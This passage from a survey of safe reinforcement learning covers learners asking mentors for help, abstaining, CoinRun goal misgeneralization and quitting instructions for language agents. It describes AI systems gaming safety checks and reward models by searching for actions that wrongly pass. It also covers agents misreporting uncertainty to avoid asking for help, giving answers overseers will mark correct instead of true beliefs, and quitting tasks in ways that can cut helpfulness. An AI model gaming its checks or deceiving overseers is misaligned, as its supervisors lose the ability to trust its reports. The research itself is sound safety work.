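A learner with access to a mentor still needs to work out when to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that advice carries over between similar situations, which they call local generalisation. Under this assumption, if a learner reuses the mentor's action from one situation in a second situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is lower than the mentor's by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

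They prove that even with this assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible in general unless the learner keeps asking at a steady rate. The proof uses many small risks. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and the safe action can differ between sections. The wrong action carries a risk of one in 20,000 at the middle of a section and no risk at its edges, so its average risk is one in 40,000.

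A learner that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and must guess in the rest. It will choose wrongly about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000, although the mentor would never have caused one.

The result changes if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a set of rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "safe above some value" have a VC dimension of 1 because they can label any single number safe or unsafe, but can't label a lower number safe and a higher one unsafe. If the set of possible mentor policies has a finite VC dimension and the situations aren't too concentrated, Plaut, Zhu and Russell's learner can make its total risk of catastrophe approach the mentor's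 while asking the mentor less and less often. If the set has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement, this holds however the situations are spread.

The learner in the 2025 paper works in a similar way:

1. It keeps a weight for each of many candidate policies and uses these weights to propose an action.
2. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar, and the mentor chose that same action.
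3. If that situation is too far away, or there isn't one, it asks the mentor and copies the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. It also asks at random from time to time, and reduces the weights of policies that would have disagreed with the mentor.

The weights limit how often the learner disagrees with the mentor, and the distance check limits how much harm each disagreement can do. Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner with this kind of protection against catastrophe also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor. They split the regret into one part that arises when the learner reaches worse situations than the mentor and another that arises when it chooses worse actions in the situations it reaches. Local generalisation limits both parts.

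Their main theorem is that regret and the number of requests for help both grow more slowly than time, even if some mistakes are permanent and the number of possible situations is infinite. The share of steps on which the learner asks therefore falls towards zero. They believe this is the first such proof for a learner that is never reset in an unknown, high-stakes environment.

However, the share of steps on which the learner asks can fall very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on this share shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. The table leaves out the constants, so it shows only the trend, not how often a real learner would ask.

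| Numbers describing a situation | After a million steps | After a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a robot that compares raw pixels. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of training data could greatly improve the bounds, because the learner would no longer have to ask questions across the whole input space.

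The most important assumption is that the learner can measure similarity perfectly. It needs the exact distance to the nearest relevant situation, though it doesn't need to know how situations are encoded. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. The encoding must also reflect risk. In their example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray probably carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a good encoding would have to place the two spots far apart. For the coffee robot, the encoding would have to place a work surface with a vase far from one without, which feature collapse could prevent.

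The theorem's guarantee also depends on the mentor, since the learner ends up only about as safe as the person it copies. The algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because listing the candidate policies takes too much computation.

### Learning without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an action known to be safe. At each step, the learner either commits to a policy it has already learned or abstains for a reward of zero. Committing can earn at most 1 but can lose an unlimited amount. If the learner abstains, it doesn't find out what committing would have earned.

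Each situation is described by its distance from a central point where the policy is known to work. The assumptions are that the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance and that situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

A learner that always commits on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if situations very far from the centre are common enough. If every situation is very far from the centre, no learner can do well, because none can find out whether committing is good without risking disaster.

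The algorithm therefore draws a trusted region around the centre and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small boxes and commits in each one until evidence shows that committing there is harmful. For any fixed distribution of situations, its average loss compared with the best possible choices falls towards zero over time.

The radius of the trusted region is the natural logarithm of the planned number of steps, or about 13.8 for a million steps. If L is 1, a single mistake inside the region can lose almost 14 times the largest possible reward. That loss is acceptable over a million steps if it can be made up later, but not if the mistake kills someone. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable, since a long enough future can always outweigh it.

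The number of boxes also grows quickly with the number of measurements that describe a situation. For a million steps, there are about 2,800 boxes with one measurement, 600,000 with two and 44 million with three. With three, the learner would have far more boxes than steps, so it couldn't visit most of them.

Unlike SafeOpt, the algorithm doesn't use good results to extend the trusted region, though Liaw and Plaut suggest adding this as a future improvement. They also note that the algorithm requires L and the amount of noise in the rewards as inputs, which an engineer may not know.

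### Asking for help in CoinRun

CoinRun, a simple video game, is a good test of whether current networks can detect the kind of change that these theorems assume they can detect. A character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a version in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training but is placed at random during testing. The trained agent usually runs past the coin to the far wall, because its training data fit both "get the coin" and "go to the right" and it learned the second goal instead of the intended one.

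In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask for help from a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places. They tested five signals for deciding when to ask, all based on the first agent's action scores, including the probability of its top action. All five improved the first agent's results, but it mostly asked after it had reached the far wall and rarely when it came to the misplaced coin.

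They also tried a trained anomaly detector, Deep SVDD, using either the screen image or the agent's internal features. It did better than the action scores, but no better than asking for help at random moments. To see how much improvement was possible, they then trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Training on the test levels would be cheating in a real application, but here it helps explain the failure.

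| What the controller received | Asked when the coin was visible | Asked when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both controllers did much better than the other methods, but only the first responded to the coin. The second asked for help near ledges, where a good jump often happened to lead to the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features probably don't represent the coin. If so, no uncertainty score calculated from those features could reliably detect that the coin had moved.

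In a 2026 follow-up that Plaut describes, the mentor kept control for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. The two best rules were now to ask when the top action's probability was low and to ask with a fixed probability at every step. Rules based on an ensemble and on Deep SVDD did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask.

The fixed-probability rule succeeds because the agent gets help mostly on levels that are taking a long time, which often means that it has missed the coin. If it asks with a probability of 1% at each step, it has a 39% chance of having asked after 50 steps and an 87% chance after 200. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no harm. If the wall were deadly, the help would often come too late. Letting the mentor keep control may also have favoured rules that ask late, since the mentor can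 go back for the coin.

More varied training may work better when designers can foresee the change. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), the agent instead keeps learning on the test levels without being told its rewards. But asking for help is meant for changes nobody foresaw, and in CoinRun the standard detectors missed even a very simple change.

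### Telling language agents when to quit

Language agents can act cautiously without a separate uncertainty score if their instructions tell them when to stop. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested this with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The requests are harmless but leave out important details. In one, a user asks an agent to give Alice Smith delivery access without making clear which person that is.

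They ran 12 models with three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention quitting, and the second said only that the agent could quit at any time. The third said the agent must quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences, or if it needed more information or knowledge to act safely. A researcher who knew nothing about ToolEmu wrote the third set. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

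On average, the detailed instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by only 0.17. The next table compares the detailed instructions with instructions that didn't mention quitting, for seven of the models.

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Change in helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
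| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.88 | 1.55 | −0.15 | 48% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 | 1.30 | −0.13 | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | +0.06 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

The average loss in helpfulness understates the loss for the models that quit most often. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open-weight models gained only about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful, which brings the average loss close to zero.

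Surprisingly, Claude 4 Sonnet could quit 72% of its tasks and remain almost as helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues think that agents mostly quit tasks they would have failed anyway. The scoring model may also have given agents some credit for sensibly explaining why they stopped. Helpfulness was already low, at about 1 out of 3 for most models, so it couldn't fall far. Quitting could reduce helpfulness more on everyday tasks with clear instructions.

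The experiment doesn't show whether quitting itself made the difference, because the detailed instructions also draw attention to safety. The researchers didn't test instructions that draw attention to safety without mentioning quitting, though Plaut says they plan to. Qwen3-32B also scored some of its own work, since it was one of the models tested. Still, a few added sentences more than doubled some models' safety scores, so this is an easy precaution to try. GPT-5's results suggest that a better model can also be fairly safe without quitting often.

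### Searching for actions that look safe

A learner that chooses among many possible actions, unlike a classifier, tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. Suppose 1,000 actions are equally good, but the learner's estimate of each one's value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The action with the highest estimate will look about 3.2 points better than it is, because choosing the highest estimate also selects one of the largest errors.

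One remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each value estimate. This helps if the estimated uncertainty is high wherever the value estimate is wrong, but the uncertainty estimate has errors too. If a safety check wrongly passes one harmful action in 10,000, a learner that considers 10,000 harmful actions at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes. A strong search can raise that chance by following the check's gradient to an action that passes.

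Evidence for this comes from outside safe learning. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting maliciously altered images by designing the alterations to evade them. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, reduced this kind of exploitation but didn't eliminate it, because the members shared some errors.

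A learner can limit the problem by searching less aggressively. In quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, the learner draws possible actions from a trusted source, such as a model of what people do, and chooses at random from the best-scoring tenth. No action then becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted source. If actions from that source would cause a certain accident once in 10,000 tries, the learner will cause it at most once in 1,000. However, the learner gives up the very best actions, and the trusted source has to be quite safe already.

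The learner in Plaut and colleagues' theorem has a similar protection. It acts alone only if the mentor chose the same action in a nearby situation, so a high score alone doesn't let it take an unusual action. But if the distance measure has errors, a learner that can steer itself into new situations might still end up in one that wrongly looks familiar.

### Misreported uncertainty

Asking for help also depends on the learner reporting its uncertainty honestly. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport it and avoid asking, but replies that asking for help should be part of training from the start, not just a way to catch a finished system that is already misaligned. An agent trained to be uncertain about its true objective has a reason to ask, because the answer helps it pursue that objective.

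Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather, with people checking its answers against weather station readings. Training could produce an agent that reports what it believes about the weather, or one that gives the answer it predicts people will mark as correct. As long as the instruments work, both agents give the same answers and get the same reward, so training doesn't favor either. If the wind gauge later jams at zero during a storm, the first agent reports strong wind and the second reports none.

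This is the problem of compatible boundaries again, with honesty as the concept to be learned. Either kind of agent could say that it is sure, or that an action is safe. The rewards for calibrated confidence described earlier work on questions with checkable answers, but an agent could behave differently on questions that nobody can check.

The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely. It applies to training methods that don't distinguish between equally capable agents, so a method that examined an agent's internal workings might avoid it. It also matters less for a coffee robot that doesn't plan around its supervisors than for an advanced agent that does.

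### When help is scarce

A learner that reports its uncertainty accurately can still ask for more help than people can give. If 1,000 robots each make 1,000 decisions a day and ask for help with 1% of them, they produce 10,000 questions a day. At a minute per answer, that would take 21 people working eight hours without a break, and some decisions can't wait a minute.

Plaut replies that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision, but expects commercial pressure to make companies deploy them unsupervised anyway. This is one reason to study learners that abstain without a mentor. Asking for help only when it matters most also saves people time. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) designed an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid states a robot can't recover from alone, such as having pushed an object off a table, so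 that people don't have to watch the robot constantly.

Abstaining is useful only if there is a safe way to do it. Stopping is usually harmless for a robot in a kitchen, but not for a car on a motorway or a surgical robot halfway through an operation. Designers may need to prepare a different fallback for each stage of a task, and the learner may have to ask before it starts something it can't safely interrupt.

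### Learning a cautious version of a human concept

A learner would need much less help if it could infer a cautious boundary for a concept such as "harmful" from a few clear examples. The boundary could rule out many harmless actions, as long as it ruled out every harmful one. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible when the examples come from a narrow range of situations.

In 2022, Alex Flint and colleagues discussed "automated ontology identification", which means automatically finding how a human concept corresponds to the concepts inside an AI system. Suppose a method could take a narrow set of labelled examples and return a boundary that is never wrong about what is safe but still covers at least some new cases. Its new answers could then serve as further examples for another run. If every run made progress, the method could extend the concept far beyond anything a person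 had labelled. Flint and colleagues find it implausible that a small, narrow set of examples could determine so much about what people mean.

The case of the vase supports their doubts, because examples of empty work surfaces don't contain the information a method would need to judge it correctly.

One reply is that it could, because an advanced AI system may already have learned a great deal about people, including that they dislike broken vases. The labelled examples would then only have to identify which of its concepts people mean by "harmful", which takes much less information than teaching the concept from scratch. But several concepts might fit the examples, such as "harmful" and "what people would call harmful", as with the two weather agents.

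Another reply is that a cautious boundary doesn't have to keep growing. In the robot arm example, the first measurement showed that speeds up to 1.4 were safe. The lower bound at 1.4 is zero, so repeating the calculation without another measurement doesn't extend the safe range. SafeOpt extends it only because it takes a new measurement at each step.

This makes a modest version of the idea quite plausible. If a learner has a reliable limit on how quickly harm can change between situations, it can go a little beyond its examples and then ask. The stronger version, in which the learner keeps going without asking, needs another source of information about what people mean. Nobody has yet shown how to guarantee that an AI system's existing concepts can provide that information.
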